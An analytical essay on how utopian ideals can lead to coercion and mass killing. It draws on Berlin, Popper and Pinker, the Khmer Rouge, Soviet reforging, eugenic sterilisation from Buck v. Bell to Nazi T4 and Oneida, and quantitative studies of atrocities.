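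Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* describes another way an ideal can lead to coercion. It distinguishes negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by other people, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. We sometimes say that an addict is not his own master because his craving overrides what he really wants. A ruler can extend this reasoning to a whole population. He claims to know what people would want if they were fully rational, and says that forcing them to do it frees them. This is dangerous because a victim's protest normally shows that something is wrong, but the ruler can now dismiss it as coming from the victim's irrational side.

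Berlin regarded positive liberty as a genuine value that rulers had abused. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that any adequate account of freedom must judge some desires to be more important than others. Someone whose panic keeps him from taking a job he badly wants is less free than he could be, even though nobody is stopping him. Taylor seems right, but a friend can point this out without having the power to coerce him.

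Value pluralism is a strong argument against perfect harmony, but a much weaker one against great improvement. Two values that conflict at their extremes can still both increase from their current levels. The abolition of slavery increased both liberty and equality, although it took away slave owners' liberty to own people. Berlin's argument shows that beyond some point more equality must reduce liberty, but not how far away that point is. A reformer can accept everything Berlin says about conflicting values and still want a society far better than any existing one, as long as he doesn't claim that this society will contain every good in full.

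Berlin also varied in how strongly he stated the practical danger. In 1988 he said that utopias "can prove literally fatal" as guides to conduct. In a 1994 address written for the University of Toronto, he said that the search for a single true ideal "invariably leads to coercion", according to the text in Tarnmoor's *Beware of the Passionate Idealist* (2014). Schneiderman's *Isaiah Berlin's Critique of Idealism* (2014) discusses this address. The earlier, weaker claim is easier to defend. Berlin also allowed that coercion for short-term goals may be justified if people are desperate enough. He objected to causing deaths that are certain now for the sake of a distant and doubtful benefit.

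### The arithmetic of a boundless good

The psychologist Steven Pinker explains the danger as a calculation. In an interview in Reason's *The Decline of Violence*, he describes utopia as "infinite good forever". To a movement that expects this, the good outweighs any amount of violence, and opponents seem "arbitrarily evil" because they are keeping everyone from it. In a passage from his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, quoted by the blog Daughter Number Three (2011), he follows the same reasoning to ask how many people it would be permissible to sacrifice, and answers that "a few million seems like a pretty good bargain".

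The calculation multiplies the value of the ideal by how much an act raises the chance of reaching it, then compares the result with the harm the act does. Suppose a ruler values his ideal society as highly as saving 10 billion lives. He thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that killing a million opponents would raise this to 51 per cent. One per cent of 10 billion is 100 million, a hundred times the number killed. If he valued the ideal at only 50 million lives, the gain would be 500,000, which is less than the million killed. If he values it infinitely, even a one-in-a-trillion improvement in the odds justifies, by this calculation, killing any number of people.

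| Value of the ideal, in lives | Believed effect of the killing on the chance of success | Expected gain or loss, in lives | Cost, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | +1 percentage point | +500,000 | 1 million |
| 10 billion | +1 percentage point | +100 million | 1 million |
| 10 billion | −1 percentage point | −100 million | 1 million |
| Infinite | any increase | infinite gain | any finite number |

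As the second row shows, the value doesn't have to be infinite, only very large. Calculations about how many people might live in the far future have the same form. But a large value doesn't justify the killing by itself. In the third row, the ruler values the ideal just as highly but thinks the killing would make success slightly less likely, for example because it would start a civil war. By the same arithmetic, the killing is now wrong a hundred times over. The value of the ideal therefore magnifies whatever effect the ruler already expects violence to have. To judge that effect correctly, he would need the knowledge that planners lack, and if he has silenced his critics, nobody is left to tell him when he is wrong about whether violence helps.

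The calculation also assumes that enough benefit to some people can justify any harm to others. Popper rejected this, saying that we may not treat one generation's misery as a means to the happiness of later ones, and that neither the amount of happiness nor the number of generations improves the argument. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether the ideal is worth 50 million lives or infinitely many. But he also said that we should never balance anybody's misery against somebody else's happiness, which is too strict for ordinary government. A state that builds a railway knows that accidents will probably kill some workers and that most passengers will only save time. A rule against deliberately killing people for the benefit of others would block the ruler's calculation and still allow the railway.

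Pinker's claim about opponents needs an extra step. In a passage quoted in Kling's *Steven Pinker on Utopian Ideologies*, he asks how evil people must be if they are "the only thing standing in the way". In the example above, an editor whose articles lowered the chance of success by one percentage point would have done as much expected harm as 100 million deaths. That makes her dangerous, but she is evil only if she knows what she is preventing. A ruler who thought she was honestly mistaken would still have a reason to silence her, but no reason to hate her. Pinker accordingly lists demonising a group as a separate feature of deadly ideologies, though he says the two often go together.

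Pinker shows how someone could reason from a utopia to mass murder. This isn't evidence that mass murderers did reason this way, since people who kill from fear or ambition can also quote the slogan about eggs. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014) describes six recurring mechanisms by which ideologies justify atrocities, so one calculation is unlikely to explain every atrocity.

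### Democratic Kampuchea, 1975–79

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement led by Pol Pot that ruled Cambodia as Democratic Kampuchea, is probably the clearest example of a government trying to create an ideal society almost immediately.

Khmer Rouge soldiers entered the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 and ordered everyone to leave. The city held two million people or more, most of them refugees from the civil war. Soldiers told them that American planes were about to bomb the city and that they could return in a few days. They emptied even the hospitals, and thousands of people died on the roads. The Khmer Rouge emptied the other towns too. Phnom Penh was short of food, since an American airlift had been supplying it, but the shortage doesn't explain why the government never let people return. The Khmer Rouge had also emptied the town of Oudong after capturing it in 1974, so this was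 already their practice.

The new Khmer Rouge government abolished money, markets and private property, and decided not to issue the banknotes it had printed. It closed most schools and forced Buddhist monks out of their robes. People worked on the land or on irrigation projects, and from about 1976 most had to eat in communal halls. Officials distinguished "base people", who had lived in Khmer Rouge areas before the victory, from "new people" from the towns, who generally received less food and were trusted less. The constitution of January 1976 gave every citizen the right to worship, but the same article banned "reactionary" religions, and no independent court could enforce the right.

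In 1976 the Khmer Rouge drew up a four-year plan that called for three tonnes of rice per hectare across Cambodia, two or three times the usual pre-war yield. The government intended to sell the surplus abroad to buy machinery. Local leaders who could not produce that much sent the required rice anyway and left their own people hungry. A party report in December 1976 blamed such problems on a sickness within the party and on hidden enemies.

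The purges grew much larger after that. S-21, a secret prison in Phnom Penh, held at least 12,000 people and executed nearly all of them. Many were party officials and soldiers. Interrogators tortured them until they confessed to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam and named other supposed traitors, which led to more arrests. In 1978 the leadership turned on the whole Eastern Zone, which bordered Vietnam, and accused its people of having Vietnamese minds in Khmer bodies. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that this purge killed at least 100,000 people.

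Kiernan puts deaths at about 1.67 million in a population of 7.89 million, or 21 per cent. The demographer Patrick Heuveline estimated in 2015 that probably between 1.2 and 2.8 million people died, or 13 to 30 per cent of the population. The historian Michael Vickery, who assumed a smaller starting population, estimated about 740,000 deaths, or roughly a tenth. Estimates of the share that the regime killed directly range from about a third to somewhat more than half; the rest died of hunger, disease or overwork. By comparison, 30 million deaths in the Great Leap Forward would be less than 5 per cent of China's population at the time.

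The historian Eric Weitz has argued that a utopian vision was central to the mass killings in Cambodia, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Bosnia. The blog Far Outliers (2006) reproduces an objection that this groups together two different kinds of case. It holds that Soviet and Cambodian leaders had an elaborate theory of class that justified mass murder, while the Nazi and Bosnian killers relied on ethnic and religious divisions. On this account, utopianism explains more of the killing in Cambodia than in Germany or Bosnia.

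Abolishing money and permanently emptying the towns do seem to need the utopian explanation, because a frightened or vengeful government could have killed its enemies without abolishing money. The rice plan also fits Popper's account, because leaders who could not admit that the planned yields were impossible needed someone to blame for the missing rice.

Death rates varied widely between groups, though, and the ideal of a classless farming society explains this variation less well. Kiernan estimates that 15 per cent of the rural Khmer among the base people died, compared with 25 per cent of Khmer from the towns. About 36 per cent of the Cham, a Muslim minority, died, as did half of the urban Chinese. Nearly all of the ethnic Vietnamese who had remained in the country were killed. Kiernan concludes that racism and the leaders' desire for power mattered more than class. The urban Chinese and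 urban Khmer lived under the same plan, so the difference in their death rates suggests that something besides the plan contributed.

Other historians emphasise Pol Pot's suspicion of everyone around him. The plan's failure certainly made this suspicion worse, but does not seem to have caused it, because the Khmer Rouge had begun killing communists who had trained in Vietnam several years before they had a national plan. The threat from Vietnam was also partly real. Cambodian troops attacked Vietnamese villages from 1977, Vietnam struck back, and the worst purge took place in the zone next to the border.

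Vickery gave the leaders a smaller part, arguing that poor peasants hated the cities and that their anger carried the leaders along. This would explain why conditions varied so much from district to district. The war had given peasants reasons for anger. American bombing between 1969 and 1973 killed perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 Cambodians, and the Khmer Rouge recruited in the places it had hit. But peasant anger cannot explain S-21, which reported to the top of the party.

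War and utopian ideas may have acted together. Lukes (2012) argues in *On the Moral Blindness* that communism had a powerful hold on its followers because it explained all of human history and promised liberation, and that this hold was strongest during social crisis and the threat of military defeat. A Library of Social Science review of Weitz's book similarly describes rigid ideas about human groups combining with wartime conditions to release violence.

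Vietnam and Laos are useful comparisons with Cambodia. Both came out of the same regional war and had endured heavy American bombing, and communist parties took power in both in 1975. Both governments sent large numbers of people to harsh re-education camps, but neither permanently emptied its capital or caused the deaths of a fifth of its population, as Cambodia's did. This suggests that neither the war alone nor the communist ideal alone, which all three parties professed, was enough to cause what happened in Cambodia. The Cambodian party tried to reach that ideal faster and feared its own members more. Its vision of the future explains the speed better than it explains the fear.

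## Past attempts to remake human beings

Popper argued that utopian planners are tempted to change people who don't fit the plan. A society without wages, for example, needs people who will work hard for no personal gain. If they won't, the planner has to change either the plan or the people. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper warned that a planner who changes the people can no longer test the plan. When citizens dislike the new society, the planner can say that they are not yet fit to live in it, so their unhappiness never counts as evidence against the plan.

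### The Soviet "new man"

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the Russian civil war, predicted in the last pages of *Literature and Revolution* (1924) that people who had taken control of their economy would next take control of their own bodies, including their breathing, digestion and reproduction. He wrote that the species would undergo "artificial selection and psycho-physical training" until the average person reached the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx.

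Trotsky's vision had no fixed end state. He thought that "parties" would form around rival methods of education, and that people would keep testing and correcting their way of life. This somewhat resembles Popper's trial and error. But Trotsky also considered the "open Soviet dictatorship" an advance on parliaments, and he didn't explain who would stop an experiment that was going badly. He wrote that he had "not the slightest fear" that mankind would show bad taste in redesigning the earth.

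The Soviet government tried to remake people through upbringing and work, and never adopted selective breeding. In 1936 the American geneticist Hermann Muller, who was working in Moscow, wrote to Stalin to propose inseminating women with the sperm of outstanding men. Stalin disliked the idea, and Muller left the country the next year. Soviet schools taught many people to read, and literacy among those aged 9 to 49 rose from about 57 per cent in 1926 to 87 per cent in 1939. Schools and youth organisations also taught children to put the collective before themselves and their families.

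The Soviet government described forced labour as re-education for adults it regarded as criminals or class enemies. The best-known example is the White Sea–Baltic Canal, which prisoners dug between 1931 and 1933, largely with hand tools. Officials called this re-education "reforging" and offered shorter sentences to prisoners who worked hard. A group of writers led by Maxim Gorky then published a book claiming that work on the canal had turned thieves and saboteurs into enthusiastic builders of socialism. About 12,000 prisoners died there by the official count, and some historians think the true figure was twice as high.

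Historians disagree about whether officials believed in reforging. Steven Barnes argues that many did, and points out that the camps released a fifth or more of their prisoners in a typical year. But Golfo Alexopoulos has found that camps often released prisoners who were close to death, which improved the mortality figures and makes the release rate weaker evidence of re-education. Anne Applebaum puts more weight on the government's need for labour in remote regions. If she is right, the camps would probably have existed without any ideal of a new man, although the ideal made them easier to defend.

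The Soviet effort did change some people. Jochen Hellbeck studied diaries from the 1930s and found writers who sincerely tried to rid themselves of "bourgeois" feelings. Stephen Kotkin, who studied the steel city of Magnitogorsk, found that people learned to speak the official political language whatever they privately thought. In 1989, a team led by the sociologist Yuri Levada surveyed Soviet citizens and described a typical person who relied on the state and evaded its rules when he could.

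Germany offers a better test of how far communism changed people, because East and West Germans had lived under the same governments until 1945. In 2007 the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported that East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people, especially if they had lived under communism for a long time. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. Communist governments seem to have changed what people expected of the state, but decades of control over schools, newspapers and jobs did not produce a population of selfless workers.

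### Galton's programme and Carrie Buck

Eugenicists tried to change who had children. Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and defined it as "the science of improving stock" (quoted in Cavaliere, 2018, *Looking into the shadow*). He had counted the relatives of eminent men and found far more eminent people among them than chance would explain. He concluded that ability was largely inherited, although a judge's son also benefits from his father's money and friends. Galton wanted able people to marry early and have large families, and the "unfit" to have fewer children. His follower Karl Pearson went further, claiming that all human qualities were inherited "in a marked and probably equal degree", according to *The Groundwork of Eugenics* (1909), a review of his lecture.

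Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. State courts struck down several of the early laws, so a lawyer drafted Virginia's 1924 law to survive a challenge. It allowed the superintendent of a state institution to have an inmate sterilised for a supposedly hereditary mental condition, but only after a hearing, with notice to the inmate and a guardian. The inmate could then appeal to the courts.

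Virginia chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old inmate of its Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, as the test case for its sterilization law. Officials classed her, her mother and her baby daughter as feeble-minded. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) praised the law's safeguards and upheld the operation. He reasoned that a state that can ask its best citizens to die in war can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Only Justice Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons.

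The historian Paul Lombardo later showed how little the safeguards had protected Buck. Her lawyer, a former director of the Colony and a friend of the man who had drafted the law, called no witnesses for her. She said she became pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her daughter made the school honour roll before dying at eight.

*Defending eugenics*, a philosophical paper, concedes that the evidence in *Buck v. Bell* was flimsy but argues that the ruling's moral principles are defensible. Read charitably, they allow the state to sterilise someone only if she can't make competent choices, the operation is fairly safe, and it either benefits her or prevents serious harm to future people. But these conditions protect people only if officials judge competence correctly. They misjudged Buck, and because her own lawyer was on their side, the court had little chance of discovering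 the mistake.

### A reform that democracies chose

Thirty-one American states eventually had sterilisation programmes, according to Teaching American History's introduction to Buck v. Bell, and many copied the wording of Virginia's law. California alone sterilised about 20,000 people. North Carolina's programme continued until 1977.

| Country | Period | People sterilised | Per 100,000 inhabitants |
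|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907–1970s | almost 70,000 | about 50 |
| Sweden | 1935–75 | about 63,000 | about 900 |
| Germany | 1934–45 | about 400,000 | about 600 |

The rates are rough because they use each country's population near the middle of the period. The Swedish figure also includes many women who wanted the operation, often because they already had several children. Estimates of how many people officials forced or pressured range from about 20,000 to 30,000, which would still make the Swedish rate six to eight times the American one. Officials could make sterilisation a condition of an abortion or of release from an institution, and then record that the patient had consented.

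Sweden was a democracy throughout this period, and its Social Democrats regarded sterilisation as part of building a welfare state. Cavaliere's survey of historians' work shows that supporters of eugenics elsewhere included socialists, liberals and feminists, as well as conservatives and racists. *The New Eugenics?* notes that the dedicated opposition came more from liberal and religious groups. In Britain, for example, the House of Commons refused in 1931 to let a Labour MP introduce a sterilisation bill, and Catholics were prominent among the bill's opponents.

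This history complicates the argument against utopian projects, because neither Sweden nor the American states had total control over their populations. They needed control only over people who lived in institutions or depended on officials for help. Virginia held elections, but in practice the Colony had something close to dictatorial power over Carrie Buck.

Sterilisation laws are also a problem for Popper's argument, because they were limited measures that legislators could repeal, like the piecemeal reforms he favoured. But repeal did not help the people whom doctors had already sterilised. A cautious reformer therefore has to ask whether the victims of a mistake can recover, as well as whether legislators can repeal the law.

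### From sterilisation to killing in Germany

The Nazi government passed a sterilisation law in July 1933. Doctors had to report patients with any of nine conditions, including schizophrenia, epilepsy and "congenital feeble-mindedness". Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, then decided whether to sterilise them, by force if necessary. Several thousand people, most of them women, died from the operation.

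In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorising doctors to kill incurable patients, and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. Under the programme now known as T4, asylum directors filled in a form for each patient. Three medical assessors marked the form with a plus for death or a minus for life, usually without seeing the patient. By August 1941 the programme had killed about 70,000 people in gas chambers. After a public protest by the Catholic bishop of Münster, Hitler stopped the gassings, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

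The sterilisation programme and T4 shared staff. Herbert Linden, an Interior Ministry official who had worked on the hereditary health laws, helped organise T4. Its first medical director, the psychiatrist Werner Heyde, had earlier assessed concentration camp prisoners for sterilisation. Some of the T4 assessors had served on the sterilisation courts. T4 also used a method doctors already knew, reporting patients to the state and deciding their future by diagnosis, but without the courts' hearings and appeals.

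But the aim of improving heredity explains the T4 killings poorly. T4 killed many patients who had already been sterilised and so could no longer pass anything on. Its forms recorded whether patients could work and how long they had been in an asylum, which suggests that the organisers wanted to save money and free beds for the war. Sweden and the American states also practised eugenic sterilisation for decades without moving on to mass killing. The most direct link between Germany's sterilisation programme and T4 was the belief that these patients' lives were worth little.

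### Oneida's breeding experiment

The Oneida Community, a Christian commune of about 300 people in New York State, attempted selective breeding without government backing. Its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, called this "stirpiculture", from the Latin word for stock. He taught that people could become free of sin in this life, and that every man in the community was married to every woman. The men practised a form of birth control that made unplanned children rare.

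*The Oneida Community Experiment in Stirpiculture* (Hilda Noyes and George Noyes, 1923) reports that 38 young men and 53 young women pledged themselves to the community's selective breeding experiment in 1869. The women declared that they had no rights over childbearing that could obstruct the choices of John Humphrey Noyes, the community's founder, and that they would become "martyrs to science" if necessary. Most couples applied for permission to have a child. For about fifteen months in 1875 and 1876, a committee of six men and six women decided these applications. It rejected nine out of 51 and tried to find other partners for the people it turned down. About a quarter of the births probably came from matches the committee had proposed.

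The experiment produced 58 living children and four stillbirths. Prince (2017), in *Stirpiculture*, reports that Noyes fathered nine of the children, more than any other man, because the community regarded him as its most spiritually advanced member. At first, couples were chosen mainly for spiritual maturity, which Noyes thought parents could acquire and then pass on. His son Theodore, a doctor who doubted the community's religion, shifted the emphasis to physical health.

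By 1921 only six of the 58 had died, about 13 per cent of the number expected from American death rates for 1870. Hilda and George Noyes, themselves children of the experiment, presented this as one of its outstanding results. But death rates had fallen a great deal since 1870, and the community gave its children good nursing and kept out epidemics. Theodore wrote in 1878 that the community had done little more than veto obviously unfit matches, and he credited the children's health mostly to sanitation.

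Prince gives several reasons why the experiment ended. Young members came back from Yale doubting the religion on which Noyes's authority rested. Couples who had a child together grew attached to each other, which the community condemned as selfish, and people the committee refused became resentful. Mary Jones and Victor Hawley, for example, wanted a child together, but the committee judged her too sickly. She later had a stillborn child by another man, and in 1877 she and Hawley left. Local clergy were campaigning against the community's sexual practices, and in June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada, fearing arrest. In August the members voted to give up group marriage, and the breeding experiment ended with it.

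Participation was only partly voluntary. Most members believed that Noyes spoke for God, and older members introduced girls to sex soon after puberty, when the girls could hardly have refused. But adults who objected could leave, as Jones and Hawley did, and the members could vote to end the experiment, whereas Carrie Buck had neither option.

### Separating the faults

Critics of eugenics often blame its bad science, and much of the science was bad. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a condition caused by two copies of a recessive gene. About 198 others carry one copy and are healthy, so carriers hold 99 per cent of all the copies. If *q* is the gene's frequency, sterilising everyone with the condition reduces it to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. Halving it from 0.01 would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Sterilisation would work faster against a more common condition.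 The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1924 that if one person in 100 had the condition, one generation of sterilisation would cut the number of cases by about 17 per cent. But these calculations assume a single condition caused by a single gene, which "feeble-mindedness" was not.

Better science would not have made the programmes acceptable. Huntington's disease, which was on the German sterilisation list, is hereditary, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. Forcibly sterilising someone with Huntington's is still wrong. Mistaken science can also have mild results. Many Latin American eugenicists wrongly believed that parents pass on the effects of their surroundings, so they campaigned for better living conditions.

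Coercion and contempt are separate faults too. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* lists both as faults of eugenic policies, which governments imposed by force and which implied that the lives of less healthy people had less value. A government that quarantines travellers during an epidemic coerces them without despising them, and one that tells disabled people the country would be better off without people like them shows contempt without using force. Holmes's opinion did both, and I think the contempt made the coercion easier, because he would probably have examined the evidence more carefully if the state had wanted to operate on people he respected.

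*Rare disease genomics and justice*, a report on a 2025 workshop, says the fault was in putting an abstract idea of population health above individuals. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and his colleagues disagree. Cavaliere (2019), in *The problem with reproductive freedom*, quotes their view that "the social goal is not automatically suspect", and that the injustice was that the poor and disabled bore the harms while better-off people expected the benefits. This explains well who suffered, but the operations would still have been unacceptable if they had been spread evenly across all classes. Vaccination supports their view better, because it serves a collective goal and also protects the person vaccinated.

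Cavaliere reports that some philosophers, such as Nicholas Agar, consider the aim of improving heredity acceptable if nobody is coerced, while Michael Sandel thinks the drive towards perfection is wrong whatever the means. *Can we learn from eugenics?* (Wikler, 1999) examines four wrongs that might be inherent in eugenic doctrine and rejects all of them. The historical cases support Agar and Wikler to the extent that the aim did not by itself produce mass sterilisation or killing. This matters for present-day enhancement because parents might pursue the same aim without any state programme. But even without state coercion, a community that sets out to breed better people needs someone to decide which people are better. At Oneida that was mostly Noyes, who chose himself more often than he chose anyone else.

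## What the record of mass killing supports

Cases like Democratic Kampuchea and Münster are not enough to show that utopian aims cause mass killing. Historians would also need a pattern across many cases, evidence that the killers acted for the sake of the ideal, and a comparison with governments that had no such ideal.

A list of only the governments that committed mass killing can overstate or understate the link between utopian aims and killing. Suppose that 8 of 40 governments with utopian aims commit mass killing, and so do 8 of 160 other governments. Half of the governments on the list would be utopian, which looks like no effect, but the rate of mass killing would be 20 per cent among utopian governments and 5 per cent among the others. If 160 governments were utopian and 40 were not, the list would be the same, but the rate would be 5 per cent among utopian governments and 20 per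 cent among the others.

Motive is also hard to establish. Private papers are better evidence of it than speeches, and so are decisions that make no sense without a utopian ideal, such as the Khmer Rouge's abolition of money.

### The deadliest events since 1800

David Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, looked for a pattern in the 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these events killed about 266 million people, and the ten worst account for 181 million, or 68 per cent. Althaus and colleagues consider ideological fanaticism a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the regimes of Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the deaths in the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium mainly to greed, and the First World War mainly to competition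 between great powers.

They define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They sorted deaths by type of regime and by whether the killers were fanatical, using only events that each killed more than 500,000 people. These events killed 253 million people in total.

| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths | Share of the 253 million |
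|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

The last two rows leave about 39 million deaths outside both categories. Of the 174 million deaths they attribute to fanatics, 138 million occurred under totalitarian regimes. This overlap is partly due to their definition of totalitarianism, which includes complete ideological control. A regime with no strong ideology could hardly count as totalitarian, however many people it killed.

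Althaus and colleagues call fanaticism a "major driver" when it was at least among the handful of most important causes, alongside others such as economic instability and rivalry for power. They say they aren't historians and are uncertain about many of their classifications. They split the Second World War into three entries, which raises the number of fanatical ones. Adjusting for world population would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduced the fanatical entries to seven. But these choices don't much affect the main result, because the Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion together killed over 100 million people, however they are grouped.

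The definition of fanaticism causes more trouble because it includes a willingness to use brutal violence, a criterion that anyone who organises a mass killing automatically meets. The judgments about who was certain, and who hated whom, were also made by people who already knew who had killed. The data contain only atrocities, so they cannot show how many fanatical governments killed nobody.

The authors left out accidental famines because they wanted to learn what powerful people want, and accidents reveal little about that. They excluded the Great Leap Forward, whose roughly 30 million deaths they describe as unintended consequences of "delusional agricultural theories". They included the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse.

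The two famines are hard to separate so sharply. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* describes the Chinese one as "entirely man-made". Mao doesn't seem to have set out to starve anyone, but his government kept taking grain after Peng Dehuai's warning, and local officials beat some of the victims to death.

Counting only intentional killings is the wrong way to test the argument against utopian projects, because it excludes the many deaths that, in Popper's account, planners cause through errors nobody corrects. But anyone who includes the deaths from the Great Leap Forward should also include those from the famines in British India, which killed some 25 to 30 million people under a government that had no plan for an ideal society and often refused to interfere with the grain trade. Adding 30 million deaths in China to the fanatical total and 27.5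 million in India to the non-fanatical total would lower the fanatical share from 69 per cent to about 66 per cent.

None of these figures measures utopianism. Althaus and colleagues classified the killers by fanaticism, not by whether they had a plan for an ideal society. They write that fanatics expect victory to bring about a utopia, but a fanatic may want only to destroy an enemy, and people can pursue an ideal society without hating anyone, as the Franciscan Spirituals did.

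The Taiping Rebellion did have such a plan. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, and in 1853 his Heavenly Kingdom promised to share out the land equally and store all surplus grain in common treasuries, though it hardly carried this out. More than 20 million people died in the war that followed, many of them from hunger and disease, and the armies of the Qing dynasty killed a great many to restore the old order. The rebels' vision may have been a cause of those deaths, because without the rebellion there would have been no war, but it was not the motive of the soldiers who massacred the rebels.

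*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran 2021), a statistical study by an economist, has a similar limit. It used data for 1800 to 2020 and found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were each associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity, but these results are correlations. In Eswaran's model, the killers want territory, and a sense of "us" and "them" affects how much they care about the people who live on it. The model does not require anyone to have a vision of a perfect society.

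### Utopias of race and nation

Eric Weitz examined utopian aims specifically in *A Century of Genocide* (2003), basing his case on a similar sequence in the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Cambodia and Bosnia. A movement took power promising a future society without the people who supposedly spoiled the present one. To identify those people, its officials classified the population by race, nation or class. During a war or political upheaval, they moved from discrimination to deportation and killing, and drew many ordinary citizens into taking part.

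Weitz thought that race and nation were especially dangerous categories because people cannot leave them. A landlord can lose his land, but a regime that considers a person's nature inherited gives him no way to become acceptable. Weitz argued that Soviet policy sometimes moved toward this view, although Soviet leaders rejected racial theory. In February 1944, for example, the secret police deported almost all Chechens and Ingush, around half a million people, to Central Asia. They deported even loyal members of the Communist Party.

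This sequence helps explain why such regimes killed children and other people who had done nothing to oppose them. But all four of Weitz's regimes committed mass killing, so his comparison can't show how many other regimes began the sequence and stopped before mass killing. Bosnia is also an awkward example of utopianism, because the Bosnian Serb leaders wanted a connected territory with few non-Serbs, and nationalists in many countries have wanted something similar. If every wish for a homogeneous nation counts as utopian, utopian aims are too common to explain why these particular leaders killed.

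In a 2003 study, the political scientist Barbara Harff compared 35 civil wars and regime collapses that were followed by genocide or political mass murder with 91 that were not. All 126 crises began between 1955 and 1997. She measured conditions a year before the killing started, so the killing could not have produced them. Six factors together sorted about three-quarters of the crises correctly: the scale of the upheaval, an earlier genocide in the same country, autocratic government, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade, and an "exclusionary ideology".

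Harff defined an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. The odds of genocide were about two and a half times as high where the ruling elite held such an ideology. Autocracy raised the odds about three and a half times. If a crisis would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of ending in genocide (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises the chance to about 38 per cent (odds of 2.5 to 4). That is a large increase, though most such crises would still end without genocide.

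This is the kind of evidence that the claim about probability needs, but Harff's category includes more than utopian beliefs. It covers strict forms of Marxism-Leninism, and also the rigid anti-communism of military governments that mainly wanted to keep society as it was. Her result supports the view that believing certain people must disappear raises the risk of genocide, but it doesn't show whether hopes for a perfect society add to that risk.

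### Killing in the name of security

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) argues that the people who organise mass killing mostly rely on ordinary ideas about security, war and public order, taken to an extreme. He thinks scholars have looked for the danger in the wrong part of ideology. The organisers describe civilians as dangerous and guilty of serious crimes, and deny that these civilians belong to the same community. They then praise the killing as a soldier's duty, promise it will bring great strategic benefits, and insist there is no alternative.

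In his account, killers respond to dangers that their own beliefs have exaggerated. In 1915 the Ottoman Empire was at war with Russia, and its leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would help the Russians. Most Armenians gave Russia no help, and other empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. The Ottoman leaders' beliefs about Armenians turned a limited worry into a mortal threat and made genocide look sensible to them.

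Such beliefs can also affect people who don't hold them. An official may doubt that his neighbours are spies but arrest them because his superiors reward arrests. He obeys out of ambition, but only the ideology explains why he was ordered to arrest those neighbours. Leader Maynard therefore thinks researchers shouldn't dismiss ideology just because they find few true believers among the killers.

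Jonathan Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* examines Stalinist repression from 1930 to 1938, the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan from 1940 to 1945, atrocities in Guatemala from 1978 to 1983, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994, according to New Books Network. These cases fit his thesis to different degrees.

Soviet repression had more than one motive. In 1930 and 1931 the government deported about 1.8 million "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants, as part of its drive to force other peasants into collective farms. The Great Terror of 1937–38 looks more like security policy. In July 1937 the secret police issued an order that gave each region a quota of people to shoot or send to camps, and over the two years they executed about 680,000 people. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin was trying to destroy a potential "fifth column" before the coming war. But Stalin also purged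 the Red Army, which left it badly weakened when Germany invaded, so the Terror protected the country only if the conspiracies he feared were real.

Security concerns and utopian goals are hard to separate in the case of the kulaks. A peasant who wanted to keep his cow threatened the Soviet government only because it had decided to end private farming. A utopian plan can thus create the enemies that a security service then removes, and Leader Maynard's contrast between revolutionary goals and security concerns doesn't capture this well.

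The Allied bombing is the best case for his view. In February 1942 the British Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. British and American bombers went on to kill several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and about as many in Japan, including perhaps 100,000 in Tokyo in one night. Both governments were democracies fighting a real and dangerous enemy, and they wanted to win the war, not to build an ideal society. People were free to criticise the bombing, and Bishop George Bell condemned it in the House of Lords in February 1944, but it continued.

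But the bombing stopped when Germany and Japan surrendered, and the Allies then shipped food to both countries. The pursuit of perfection, as Berlin described it, has no comparable event that would end the killing.

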